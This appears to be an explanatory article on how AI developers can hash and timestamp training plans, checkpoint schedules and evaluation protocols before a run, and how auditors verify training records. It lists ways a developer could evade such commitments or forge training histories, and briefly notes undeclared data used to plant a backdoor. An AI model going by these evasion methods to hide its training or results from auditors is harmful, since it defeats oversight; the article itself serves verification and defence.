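# Pre-Run Commitments to Training Plans and Evaluation Protocols by AI Developers

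## What pre-run commitments are and what problem they address

A pre-run commitment is a plan for training or testing an AI model that the developer fixes before the work begins, in a form outsiders can check. The developer writes the plan down, computes a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and publishes the hash with an independent timestamp. The plan can stay secret at first. When the developer later reveals it, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash and compare it with what the developer trained and tested. The only purpose is to show whether each decision came before or after the results.

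Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives a case where this matters. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the next threshold, CB-2, at which a model would functionally replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons.

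An outsider who wants to rely on that second judgement needs to know whether the company chose the tests, the score that would count as crossing the line, and the saved copy of the model to test before it saw the results. Anthropic may well have done so. But when a company describes the order of events in a document it finishes after the results are in, the outsider also has to take that description on trust.

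In another result from the same card, a version of the model without safeguards was tested on running online influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to tell strong models apart) and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons sound sensible, but they would be more convincing if a plan dated before anyone saw the score had listed them as grounds for setting a result aside.

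### Training runs, checkpoints, evaluations and safety frameworks

A training run is the computation that produces a model. It adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, step by step over a stream of data until the developer stops it. The run configuration is everything that defines this process: the model's architecture, the data and their order, the random seeds, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), the schedule for the size of those adjustments, and the length of the run.

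A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers routinely save checkpoints during large runs, and they can test any checkpoint, release it, or start a separate continuation, called a branch, from it. So "the model" in a report is one candidate out of many. Anthropic explains in its card that it takes checkpoints at various points and reports results from the final ones unless it specifies otherwise.

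An evaluation tests a model using a set of tasks, a way of presenting them to the model, and a way of scoring its answers. The settings matter a great deal. Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, has the same weights but stricter safeguards. Anthropic chose which of the two to use for each test and noted its choice.

A safety framework is a company's published protocol for handling the most serious risks of its models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient, and they typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. A framework's publication date shows that its thresholds were set before any later test was run. But a threshold worded as "functionally replacing rare expert talent" doesn't specify a test score.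 Someone still has to decide which tests measure that ability and what score is too high, and a published framework need not show when they decided.

### Who holds the records

The developer makes nearly all the records of its training and evaluation work. It controls the training process and the storage, and it knows about the runs it abandoned. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and outside testers contributed some. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. Even outside assessors with access to confidential material work under terms that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings.

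In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and preregistering AI tests, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers. They found very little on why the companies had picked the tests they reported, or whether the companies had run others and left them out. Developers can make a model look better than it is in many ways, such as reporting only the tests it does well on, testing it on its own training data, comparing it only with weaker rivals, or choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

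*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard public tests) and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% cut-off in about half the cases.

These problems can arise without fraud. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch date. Hindsight can also mislead researchers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe "postdiction", in which a researcher forms an explanation after seeing the data and then presents it as a prediction. A team that gets a worrying score may look for a flaw in the test and find a real one, but it probably wouldn't have looked so hard if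 the score had been reassuring. The developer of PRML, a format for locking test criteria by hash, writes on the crowdfunding site Manifund that most of the time nobody cheated, but that the evidence is missing either way.

### Why a tamper-evident log is not enough

An obvious remedy is a log that nobody can quietly edit, and some strong ones already exist. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system designed for a malicious trainer who controls the training script, the data and the storage. At every update of the weights, the system adds a signed entry to a chain. Each entry links fingerprints of the old weights, the data used and the new weights. The system also replays a random sample of updates to check that they happened as declared. In trials on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), it made a reference run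 at the top of that range at most 1.19 times slower.

A log like this gives an outsider good evidence that a given model was trained on a given stream of data, with no undeclared updates. It does not show whether the developer did other training runs, or whether anyone had chosen the safety tests before this run finished.

A developer that runs a noisy danger test several times and logs only the most reassuring score has a misleading result, even if the log is intact. If a model scores above the danger threshold in 70% of attempts, a single attempt gives a reassuring score 30% of the time. Five independent attempts give at least one reassuring score with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

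Now suppose the developer had committed, before testing, to make one attempt and report it. The commitment would not by itself reveal the four missing attempts, but staying silent about them would breach a dated promise, and an auditor, an employee or a stray file could later prove the breach. An outsider needs the plan to tell that a log is incomplete, and needs records of the attempts to check whether the developer followed the plan.

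### What the developer commits to

The plan must include three things. The first is the run configuration, which lets an outsider compare the declared data and settings with those that reproduce the saved checkpoints. The comparison can reveal undeclared data or a run that went on longer than planned.

The next item is the checkpoint schedule, which lists the points at which the developer will save a checkpoint, hash it and, where required, test it. Reviewers can use the schedule to spot missing checkpoints. A record with checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 looks complete to anyone who does not know that the developer promised one at 30,000.

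The evaluation plan covers the tests and their versions, the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring, and a decision rule stating which result leads to which action. An outsider can then check whether the company reported the tests it promised and acted as its own rule required. The decision rule is the part that can force a developer to accept an unwelcome result. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) reports that an earlier experiment in the same series failed its preregistered criteria because a median accuracy was 0.6988, just below the floor of 0.70. Without the written floor, hardly anyone would have called that a failure. Marincat let the failure stand and ran a new experiment.

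### Where the idea comes from

Medicine faced this problem before AI developers did. Drug developers had strong reasons to show that their products worked, and according to Carro and colleagues, evidence of side effects or of no effect was often suppressed. Most jurisdictions now require those who run clinical trials to register their methods and analysis plans, and to get them approved, before the trial.

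Psychology adopted a similar practice, preregistration, amid worries about findings that would not replicate. In the best-known check, researchers repeated 100 published studies and replicated the findings of only 36%, as summarised by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams. To preregister a study, researchers upload their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect data. They can keep the document hidden until they choose to release it, and they can depart from it as long as readers can see where they did.

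The third source is a newer line of work on verifying how a company trained a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines a system in which a verifier obtains snapshots of the weights taken during a large run and asks the developer for a training transcript that would reproduce them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops practical tests for such transcripts, which consist of the training data, the settings and code, and the sequence of checkpoints. Since a developer could falsify any of these, the paper proposes, among other measures, that the developer commit to its random seed before the run, which makes it much harder to construct a false history that ends in the same weights.

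These traditions have mostly developed separately. Work on verifying training covers what went into a model but little of how the developer tests it for danger. Work on preregistering evaluations usually takes the finished model as given. Reuel and colleagues include pre-run protocol steps in their reporting framework but leave documenting them to separate preregistration systems.

As of December 2026, no published scheme for AI developers appears to join run configuration, checkpoint schedule and evaluation plan in one commitment. A few come close:

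- In *OVIG* (2026), a design for outsourced training, the owner of a model publishes the starting model, data, training policy and checkpoint spacing in advance. The contractor commits to the record of the run once training is over, and a committee replays random parts of it. The object is to check that the contractor trained as instructed.
- Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have a scientist post a full "blueprint" of a run before training under it, then commit hashes of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. Their scheme can fix a goal for the finished model, but it has no committed plan of tests. Exploratory runs stay off the record by design. The authors tried it on models of at most about 500,000 parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and have not yet built the ledger that would hold the commitments.
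- Marincat did join all three, for one study. The code and decision rules went into a public archive before the random seeds existed, a list of expected file hashes followed before training, and only the final checkpoint of each of sixty small systems counted.

Marincat's study is encouraging about the feasibility of pre-run commitments, though it deviated from its own plan. The main tests were supposed to wait until all sixty systems had finished training, but the software tested each system as soon as it was done, so 59 of the 60 results existed before the last run ended. Marincat disclosed this, and readers can recognise it as a deviation because the rule was on file.

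### The assumed adversary

How well a commitment works depends on whom it has to restrain. A pre-run commitment suits what Choi and colleagues call a "covert adversary", a developer that wants to appear compliant and will lie only if it thinks it is very unlikely to be caught. Such a developer can do almost anything with its own machines and files, but it cannot break the hash function or backdate an independent timestamp. Liu and Sharma design against a more determined opponent, a trainer who will try any computationally feasible forgery.

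At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including, as appropriate, before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) explains that they also promised public transparency about this, except where it would increase risk or disproportionately expose commercial secrets. A large AI company with such promises on record has something to lose from a provable lie and a stated reason to keep its plans confidential. A hash lets it commit to those plans without revealing them. The method has little force against a developer that does not mind exposure or never commits to anything.

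A covert adversary still has ways to evade a commitment:

- train or test first, and commit afterwards as if nothing had happened yet;
- commit to several different plans and open only the one that fits;
- word the plan so loosely that almost any outcome satisfies it;
- keep some runs, branches or test attempts off the record;
- commit to one run and release a model from another;
- fabricate part of the training record;
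- amend the plan once the results are known;
- never open the commitment at all.

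## How a hash and a timestamp fix a plan in time

To commit to a plan, a developer needs a file, a random number, a hash function and somebody else's clock. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write the plan in a canonical form, a format in which the same content always gives the same bytes.
2. Draw a long random value, the salt, and put it in front of the plan.
3. Compute the hash of the salt and the plan together.
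4. Get a timestamp for the hash from an independent authority, or enter the hash in a public log, or do both.
5. Store the plan and the salt, without changing either, for as long as anyone may want to see them.
6. Open the commitment by giving the plan and the salt to an auditor, or to everybody.
7. Let the auditor recompute the hash and compare it with the dated one.

If the hashes match, the auditor is reading the same file that the developer had on that date. If the developer has lost the salt or even one character of the plan, the hashes will never match, and an outsider can't tell whether the developer lost the information by accident or is refusing to disclose it.

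### One plan, one string of bytes

A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, so two files with the same settings will have unrelated hashes if their fields are in a different order, or if the learning rate is written as 2e-3 in one and 0.002 in the other. If software re-saved the plan this way a year later, an honest developer would appear to have changed it. A developer who had changed the plan could also blame the mismatch on formatting.

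*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, is one of the numbered documents that describe internet protocols and formats. It defines a canonical form for JSON, a common text format for settings. The scheme removes white space between items, sorts the field names and allows only one way of writing each number, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. It keeps lists in their original order, which suits a training plan because the order of the data is part of what the developer commits to.

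The scheme can turn two training plans with different random seeds into the same bytes, which gives them the same hash. It stores numbers in a standard format that is exact for whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion, and seeds are often larger than that. A seed of 9007199254740993, for example, rounds to 9007199254740992. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

Once the bytes are fixed, the comparison detects any edit, even one that wouldn't change the result. The documentation of falsify, a tool for locking test criteria in the PRML format, gives an example in which someone locks a pass mark of 0.85 and later edits it to 0.80. The model's score of 0.934 clears both marks, but the tool still reports tampering because the hash has changed.

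### Binding and hiding

Write H for the hash function, s for the salt and m for the plan. The developer publishes

c = H(s ‖ m),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. This commitment has to have two properties.

The commitment is *binding* if the developer can't find a different salt and plan that give the same hash c. The developer writes both files, so it can search for any two that match, which is much easier than finding a match for one given file. With a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, the best general method still needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second. The salt should also have a fixed length, because otherwise the developer could present the last few bytes of the salt as the start of the plan.

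A weak hash function doesn't bind a developer to one plan. Since 2004, cryptographers have known how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, yet MD5 still turns up in preregistrations. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a language-model experiment, used MD5 to record its frozen list of test items. Nothing suggests that anyone exploited this weakness, but a developer with a motive to cheat could prepare two such files in advance, so an auditor shouldn't accept an MD5 hash from such a developer.

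The commitment is *hiding* if c gives an outsider no useful information about m. Nobody can reverse a good hash function, but an outsider can still hash guesses at m and check whether any result matches c. Suppose a developer hashes a short configuration without a salt. The template is public and has six fields: model size, amount of data, peak learning rate, batch size, choice of danger test and pass mark. If a competitor can list 20 plausible values for each field, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible plans. One ordinary computer can try a million a second, so it could test them all in about a minute. A competitor who already knew five of the fields would need at most 20 tries.

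A salt of 128 random bits stops this. Each of the 64 million guesses now has 3 × 10³⁸ possible salts, and the competitor would have to try them all to rule out that guess. The developer needs to keep the salt secret until it opens the commitment.

### Opening one part of the plan

An auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised needs to see the evaluation plan but not the model's architecture, which the company may regard as its most valuable secret. If the company commits to both with a single hash of one file, it has to reveal the whole file for the auditor to verify the plan, whereas a Merkle root lets it reveal only the evaluation plan.

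Take a plan in four parts. The developer hashes each part with its own salt, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

```
                     root
               /              \
           g                      h
        /     \                /     \
       a       b              c       d
       |       |              |       |
 architecture  data      checkpoint  evaluation
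                          schedule     plan
```

In symbols, d = H(0 ‖ salt ‖ evaluation plan), and a, b and c are computed the same way. These combine into g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b) and h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d), which give root = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h). The developer publishes and timestamps only the root.

To open the evaluation plan, the developer gives the auditor the plan, its salt, and the hashes c and g. The auditor computes d from the plan and salt, h from c and d, and the root from g and h, then compares that root with the published one. If they match, this evaluation plan was part of the commitment. The auditor sees nothing of the architecture except g, a hash that also depends on the data.

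Apart from the salts, this is the tree that *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines for public logs. The 0 and the 1 distinguish items from pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an original item. The proof grows slowly with the tree. For a million items, the auditor needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. This is why schemes for checking training, such as *OVIG*, use Merkle roots for long series of checkpoints.

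Each part needs its own salt because opening one part exposes the hash of its neighbour. Here the auditor receives c, the hash of a checkpoint schedule. The schedule is probably a short list of round numbers, so without a salt the auditor could guess it and check the guess against c. The commitment format should also fix the number of parts and what each one holds. Otherwise, a developer could put two evaluation plans in the same tree and open whichever turned out better. A partial opening can't show that the closed parts contain anything sensible, and the part reserved for the architecture, for example, could be blank.

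### What is lost without an outside clock

A hash carries no date. Anyone can compute one today and write last month's date beside it.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report four preregistered studies of the software around a language model, such as its prompts, token limits and answer parsers. They fixed the plan for each study before running anything on the questions reserved for its replication and final test. They give the time to the second for the first three plans, the earliest being 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026, but the only record of those times is in their private code repository. Xu and Chen explain that the published hashes let a reader check that the released plans are the files they froze, but not when they froze them.

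A repository of this kind takes the date of each entry from the computer of the person who makes it, and that person can set the date to anything. Someone who wrote the plan in mid-October, after seeing the results, could produce exactly the same record. Nothing suggests that Xu and Chen did this, and they disclosed the weakness themselves, which a cheat would be unlikely to do. But the hash does not prove that they set their margins before seeing the scores, so readers have to take their word for it, as they do with a company's system card.

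They did better with the fourth study, registering its plan with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry for research plans, at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026. They froze their own copy four minutes later, and the study finished on 7 November. A reader now has to trust OSF's clock and database, and OSF has no stake in the result.

Other papers from 2026 fall somewhere between these two arrangements:

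- Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, fixed the pass mark for a pilot experiment two days before running it. The repository was private while the paper was being drafted, so outside reviewers could not look up the entries.
- *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares dates for 88 registered predictions. In 83 cases the registration came before the recorded time of the result, and in two it did not. The remaining three have no recorded result time, and the related training began about a minute after registration, by the clocks of two different machines. A small error in either clock could reverse that order. The hosting service's own log could settle some of this, but readers have to ask for it.
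- *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of the study files with OSF at four points between 13 and 16 October. These dates are public. For the exact timing of the amendments made in between, readers depend on a private repository and the authors' run logs.

*A Concurrent Structured Record* pushed its frozen protocol to a public repository before the first model call, so the hosting company's activity log dates each step. This takes little effort and works for researchers who don't mind showing the plan. A developer that wants to keep its plan secret can publish just the hash in the same way.

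### Timestamp authorities and public logs

*RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies a timestamping service that lets a developer keep the file secret. The developer sends a timestamping authority only the file's hash and the name of the hash function. The authority checks that the hash has the right length but does not otherwise examine it. It then returns a token containing the hash, the time and a serial number, signed with a key used only for timestamping. Anyone can check the signature later without contacting the authority.

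The reader has to trust the authority's clock and its control of the signing key. Someone who stole the key could make tokens with any date, including dates before the theft, so Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can rely on any token signed with that key. They suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which may help distinguish real tokens from backdated ones. The other remedy is to get tokens from two authorities, since a forger would then need both keys. Because signing keys also age, a developer that expects to keep a plan sealed for many years should get a new timestamp over the old token while the old key is still good.

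The timestamp token does not name the person who requested it, so a developer that wants the date to count as its own has to claim the commitment publicly at the time. Two tokens for the same bytes also contain the same hash. If a company timestamped the same unsalted evaluation plan for two successive models, anyone who saw both tokens could infer that the plan had not changed. Adding a fresh salt each time prevents this.

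A public log instead keeps all entries in one growing Merkle tree, and its operator publishes the signed root. Laurie and colleagues describe such a log for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and they note that the mechanism suits any kind of data. When the log grows, the operator can prove that the old entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If a log had four entries last week and has seven today, the proof takes a single extra hash. The reader combines it with last week's root and checks that the result matches today's root.

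This makes backdating an entry hard, because the operator would have to change roots that other people have already copied. With a timestamp authority, by contrast, the public holds no record that would expose a forged old token. But a dishonest log operator can show one version of the log to the auditor and another to everybody else. Laurie and colleagues say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers who compare the roots they received would notice the difference, but somebody has to organise the comparison.

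A developer can use both, and probably should, since the extra effort and expense are negligible. For example, Falsify's public registry can attach an RFC 3161 token and an entry in Rekor, a public log, to the same hash.

### What a dated hash proves

If the hash function is secure and the timestamp is accurate, a dated commitment proves only that the file existed by time T.

The timestamp does not prove that the run began after T. A developer could train a model in March, read the scores, write a plan that fits them and timestamp it in April, and every check in the procedure would still succeed. Falsify prints this limit on its receipts, beside the statement that the file existed no later than the given time.

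A timestamp also does not prove that anyone followed the plan. Of Xu and Chen's four studies, the fourth has the best-dated plan, but they still departed from it. The plan required them to record hashes of all the test prompts before the first replication call, but they recorded each batch's hashes just before using it. After the results were in, a review found that their own rules counted this as a deviation, and they downgraded every finding of the study to a description. The timestamp played no part in detecting the lapse, which required somebody to compare the plan with the records.

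A timestamped hash also does not prove that the developer sealed only one plan, because an authority that stamps anonymous hashes will stamp twenty as readily as one.

### Showing that the run came later

A timestamp establishes the latest date on which the plan could have been written. Establishing the earliest date on which the run could have taken place requires the run to contain something that nobody could have known before a certain moment. In the same way, a newspaper in a photograph of a hostage shows that the photograph was taken after the newspaper was printed.

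A random value issued by an outsider can show that a training run came after the plan. The developer commits to its plan at time T and publishes the commitment c. Afterwards an auditor, or a public service that releases random numbers on a schedule, issues a random value V. The developer hashes c and V together to get a seed, H(c ‖ V), which it uses to set the model's starting weights and shuffle the data. When the developer reveals the plan, the auditor recomputes the seed and checks that it produces the recorded starting weights. Nobody could have known V before its release, which was after T, so the starting weights and everything computed from them came after the developer committed to the plan.

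The same method works for tests. V can pick the questions from a pool named in the plan, or set the randomness used to generate the model's answers.

For this to work, V has to be long. With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible values, and a developer could prepare a low-effort test for each one in advance. The plan should also specify beforehand which value it will use, such as the first one released after noon on a given day. Otherwise the developer could keep drawing values until it got a seed it liked.

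V must also change the outcome of the computation. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) comes close to this arrangement. The authors registered their protocol with OSF before each of two rounds of the experiment, and their code wrote the registration's web address into the round's record before sending the first question. OSF assigns the address at registration, so a record that contains it must be later than the plan. But the address did not affect the answers, so someone could have collected them first and added the address afterwards. Nobody can add a seed afterwards in this way, because a different seed gives different weights.

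Late randomness is useful in audits for the same reason. In *SciCheck*, the scientist first commits to the checkpoints. A fresh random value, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, then determines which stretches of training a verifier will repeat. The scientist can delete the checkpoints not needed for those stretches, which saves a great deal of storage.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model, and calculate how often a spot check would catch falsified work. If the company falsifies 100 of 1,000 blocks of the computation and the customer checks ten at random, the customer catches it about 65% of the time. If the company could see which ten blocks the customer would check before committing, it would falsify only other blocks, and the chance would fall to zero. Jin and colleagues prefer to start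 the audit after all the commitments are in, because checks made during training can reveal the customer's checking habits.

A random value dates only the computation that uses it. It does not rule out that the developer trained a nearly identical model with another seed the month before and learned from it which plan would look good. A value used only in testing does not date the training either. To date the training, the developer has to use V in the first training step and be able to prove that the step took place as declared.

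## Committing to a training plan and tying it to the run

To check whether a developer followed its timestamped plan, an auditor has to compare the plan with the computation that produced the model. This comparison can cover only what the plan specifies.

### What the plan must specify

A good plan would let an outsider with enough computing power repeat the run. If the plan omits a setting, the developer can later choose whatever value makes the records match the plan.

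| Setting | What a developer can do if the plan omits it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Train a wider or deeper model than the one it described |
| Initial weights | Start from a model it had already trained and present the last stretch as the whole run |
| Training data | Add undeclared data, or skip safety data it claims to have used |
| Order of the data | Steer the model through the order, or work out afterwards an order that leads to the recorded weights |
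| Random seeds | Train with several seeds and report the run that came out best |
| Optimiser and learning-rate schedule | Lower the learning rate for a while to mask the effect of undeclared data |
| Length | Stop when a test score looks good, or carry on past the declared end |
| Numerical precision, software and hardware | Blame any mismatch on rounding |

Omitting the initial weights leaves the largest loophole. As Choi and colleagues point out, a developer could claim that training started from the finished model and ran for zero steps. That record would be consistent with any dataset the developer named.

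The choice of seeds can change a result substantially. In *The norm, not the labels*, Cao and Song (2026) trained networks to predict stresses in mechanical parts, using seeds 0, 1 and 2 for each type of network. For one type, the average error over the three seeds was 31.2, on a scale where predicting no movement scores 1. Nearly all of that error came from one prediction in the run with seed 1. If they had felt free to replace that seed, the average would probably have dropped below 1.

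The hashes also have to cover the right files. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026), which describes software for training a model across many separate data holders, reports gaps in its own run records. The records identify the registered version of the code, but not the contents of files modified or added without registration. They include a hash of the file that describes the dataset, but this hash does not cover the individual data files, so someone could replace a data file without changing it. A Merkle root computed over the data itself closes this gap.

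### Code that blocks unregistered configurations

The simplest way to tie a plan to a run is to put a check at the start of the training program. Cao and Song did this for the four preregistered runs behind their claims. Before each run, they posted the plan in a public repository with a SHA-256 hash of the configuration in canonical form. At start-up, the program hashed the configuration it was about to use and started the run only if the hash matched the registered one.

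This catches ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated settings file or a forgotten command-line option. Some projects check more than the settings. In *EnvOS* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a manifest holds hashes of 29 paths in the code repository and of the packaged software environments, and the launching program rejects a run if the live files have changed. In *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model architecture, an AI agent launches the training runs. It checks the planned configurations before it requests any processors, and again once the runs have started and recorded their settings. The agent stops any run that breaks the specification, but the run's record remains.

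None of this stops a developer that wants to cheat. The developer controls the machine that does the check, so it can delete the line of code that compares the hashes or train with another program without it. It can also keep the check but change how the training code uses the settings. For example, if the configuration file gives a learning rate of 0.002 and an edited script divides that number by ten, the hash will still match because the file is unchanged. Readers of Cao and Song's paper therefore have to trust that the program with the check is the one that did the training.

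Strict checks can also stop a run that nobody has tampered with. In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), the registered code halted the main experiment twice. The first time, a programming error had overwritten a file's hash in the access log, which broke the log's hash chain. The second time, after 84 units of the experiment, one number differed from its stored value by 2.66 × 10⁻⁷, more than the registered limit of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. That limit left hardly any room for rounding, since the largest difference in the pilot had been 2.05 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers kept both aborted runs, raised the limit to 10⁻⁵ and started again.

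### Checking the weights against the committed data

An auditor who does not trust the developer's software needs evidence from the weights. The obvious method is to repeat the whole run and compare the results, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. An earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, had the auditor repeat only a few stretches between checkpoints. Other researchers then found ways to forge records that would survive this. Choi and colleagues answered the forgeries with a seed that depends on the training data:

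s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and r is a 32-bit number the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. Publicly known generators turn s into the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document produces a different seed and an unrelated order.

This helps against a forger who has a finished model and wants a false training history, with a more innocent dataset, that ends in the same weights. The forger can craft training examples that push the weights in the desired direction, but only if they know what the weights will be when each example comes up. They can't know that with this seed, because the order of the examples depends on the completed dataset, including the crafted ones.

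The seed ties the run to one dataset but doesn't show when the run happened, and the developer can still choose among about four billion seeds by changing r. An auditor could fix both problems by supplying r after the developer has committed to the data.

Next the auditor has to check that the checkpoints really follow from that data in that order. Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training moves on. For a data item d and weights W, they measure

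M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

where the loss is the model's prediction error. In an honest record, M for a stretch of data jumps at the checkpoint right after that stretch. The auditor samples 1% of the items in the stretch and counts how many rose by more than the median item in the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, about half of them will, as with coin tosses. If it is true, clearly more than half will.

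These tests take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. They require four sets of losses, each on 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training update (4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%).

The 1.3% does not include re-training, which the full protocol also needs. The auditor repeats every stretch between checkpoints where the tests suggest missing data, the held-out loss jumps, or the weights moved unusually far. It also repeats some random stretches to learn how far the weights normally move. The repeated weights must be within a set distance of the recorded ones. The main experiment had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run, so repeating a single stretch would add another 5.6% of the training compute. More frequent checkpoints would make the stretches shorter.

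That experiment used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and Choi and colleagues simulated four ways of falsifying its record:

- **Gluing two runs together.** The record switches to a different run after the ninth checkpoint, which hides whatever the second run had trained on before. The weights jump, and the model shows no trace of the data from before the switch.
- **Inventing checkpoints in between.** The forger spreads the jump over several artificial checkpoints. The held-out loss looks normal, but M does not rise where it should.
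- **Leaving data out.** The developer skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch. The test gives an upper limit on the missing share, and even at 5% it told the falsified stretches from honest ones.
- **Adding data.** The developer trains on 50% more text of the same kind, or on 5% extra computer code. The memorisation test sees nothing, because the auditor can't test items it has never heard of, but the weights move further than in neighbouring stretches.

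Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal. The tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training, which could be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour). They might also miss larger additions if the developer secretly lowered the learning rate so the weights moved no further than usual. The data-dependent seed requires all the data to exist before training, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training material. In later experiments for *OVIG*, an attacker who knew the rules got past the memorisation method in at least one setting. An auditor can still learn a good deal from these tests, but passing them doesn't prove the declared data is complete.

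### Why two honest runs give different weights

If the auditor could reproduce the developer's weights exactly, it could compare hashes. In practice the weights usually come out slightly different, because computers round, and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

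Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU split it differently, and even on one chip the order of addition can depend on which thread finishes first. The resulting rounding differences grow over many training steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of GPU with the same seed, data order and software version, and got different weights on each. An auditor who compared hashes of the weights would therefore reject an honest developer who had used a different type of GPU.

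One way to handle this is to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues require only that repeated weights land close to the recorded ones. *OVIG* instead compares gradients, the adjustments that a training step computes for the weights. Before the run, somebody repeats a short piece of honest training on various GPUs and sets limits based on how far the gradients differ. In experiments on ten types of GPU, limits from the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps, and *OVIG* triples these limits for actual use. The method caught every simulated attack, including skipped data and lower precision, and added 14.3% to the computation. It covers the adaptation of existing models and was tested on models of up to 4 billion parameters. A cheat that stays inside the limits will pass, so the limits have to be tight enough that such a cheat achieves nothing.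 *OVIG* tested this with an attacker who stayed just inside the limits, and the attack failed in every setting.

Srivastava and colleagues eliminate the differences between GPUs' results. The developer computes with more digits than it needs and rounds after each layer, which removes most rounding errors because they sit in the extra digits. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers that one GPU would round up and another down. The developer records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

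With these records, the auditor reproduced the weights bit for bit on all three types of GPU. Each side can then build a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the trees to find the first interval where they disagree, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge has to repeat only that interval.

The method makes the developer's training run take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produces about 20 megabytes of rounding records per step for a small GPT-2. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded directions per step. A dishonest developer could choose which directions to record, but this would only let it pick among nearly identical models trained on the right data. Srivastava and colleagues tested only models of up to 117 million parameters on single GPUs, and they leave training across many machines to future work.

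Developers can also force all the machines to add numbers in the same order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), the most ambitious proposal so far, is based on this approach.

### A design for proving individual training steps

The methods above require the developer to show an auditor its data and weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Before training, the developer publishes

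h_commit = H(H(arch_spec) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w₀)),

where w₀ stands for the initial weights and arch_spec is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists every operation in every layer, the optimiser, the numerical precision, the seeds, the way data reaches the model, and the exact order in which machines add up their results. The auditor sees only its hash. The formula has no salt, but the secret seeds inside arch_spec would do the same job if they are long enough. The paper also writes the last two terms in either order in different places. A working standard would have to settle on one.

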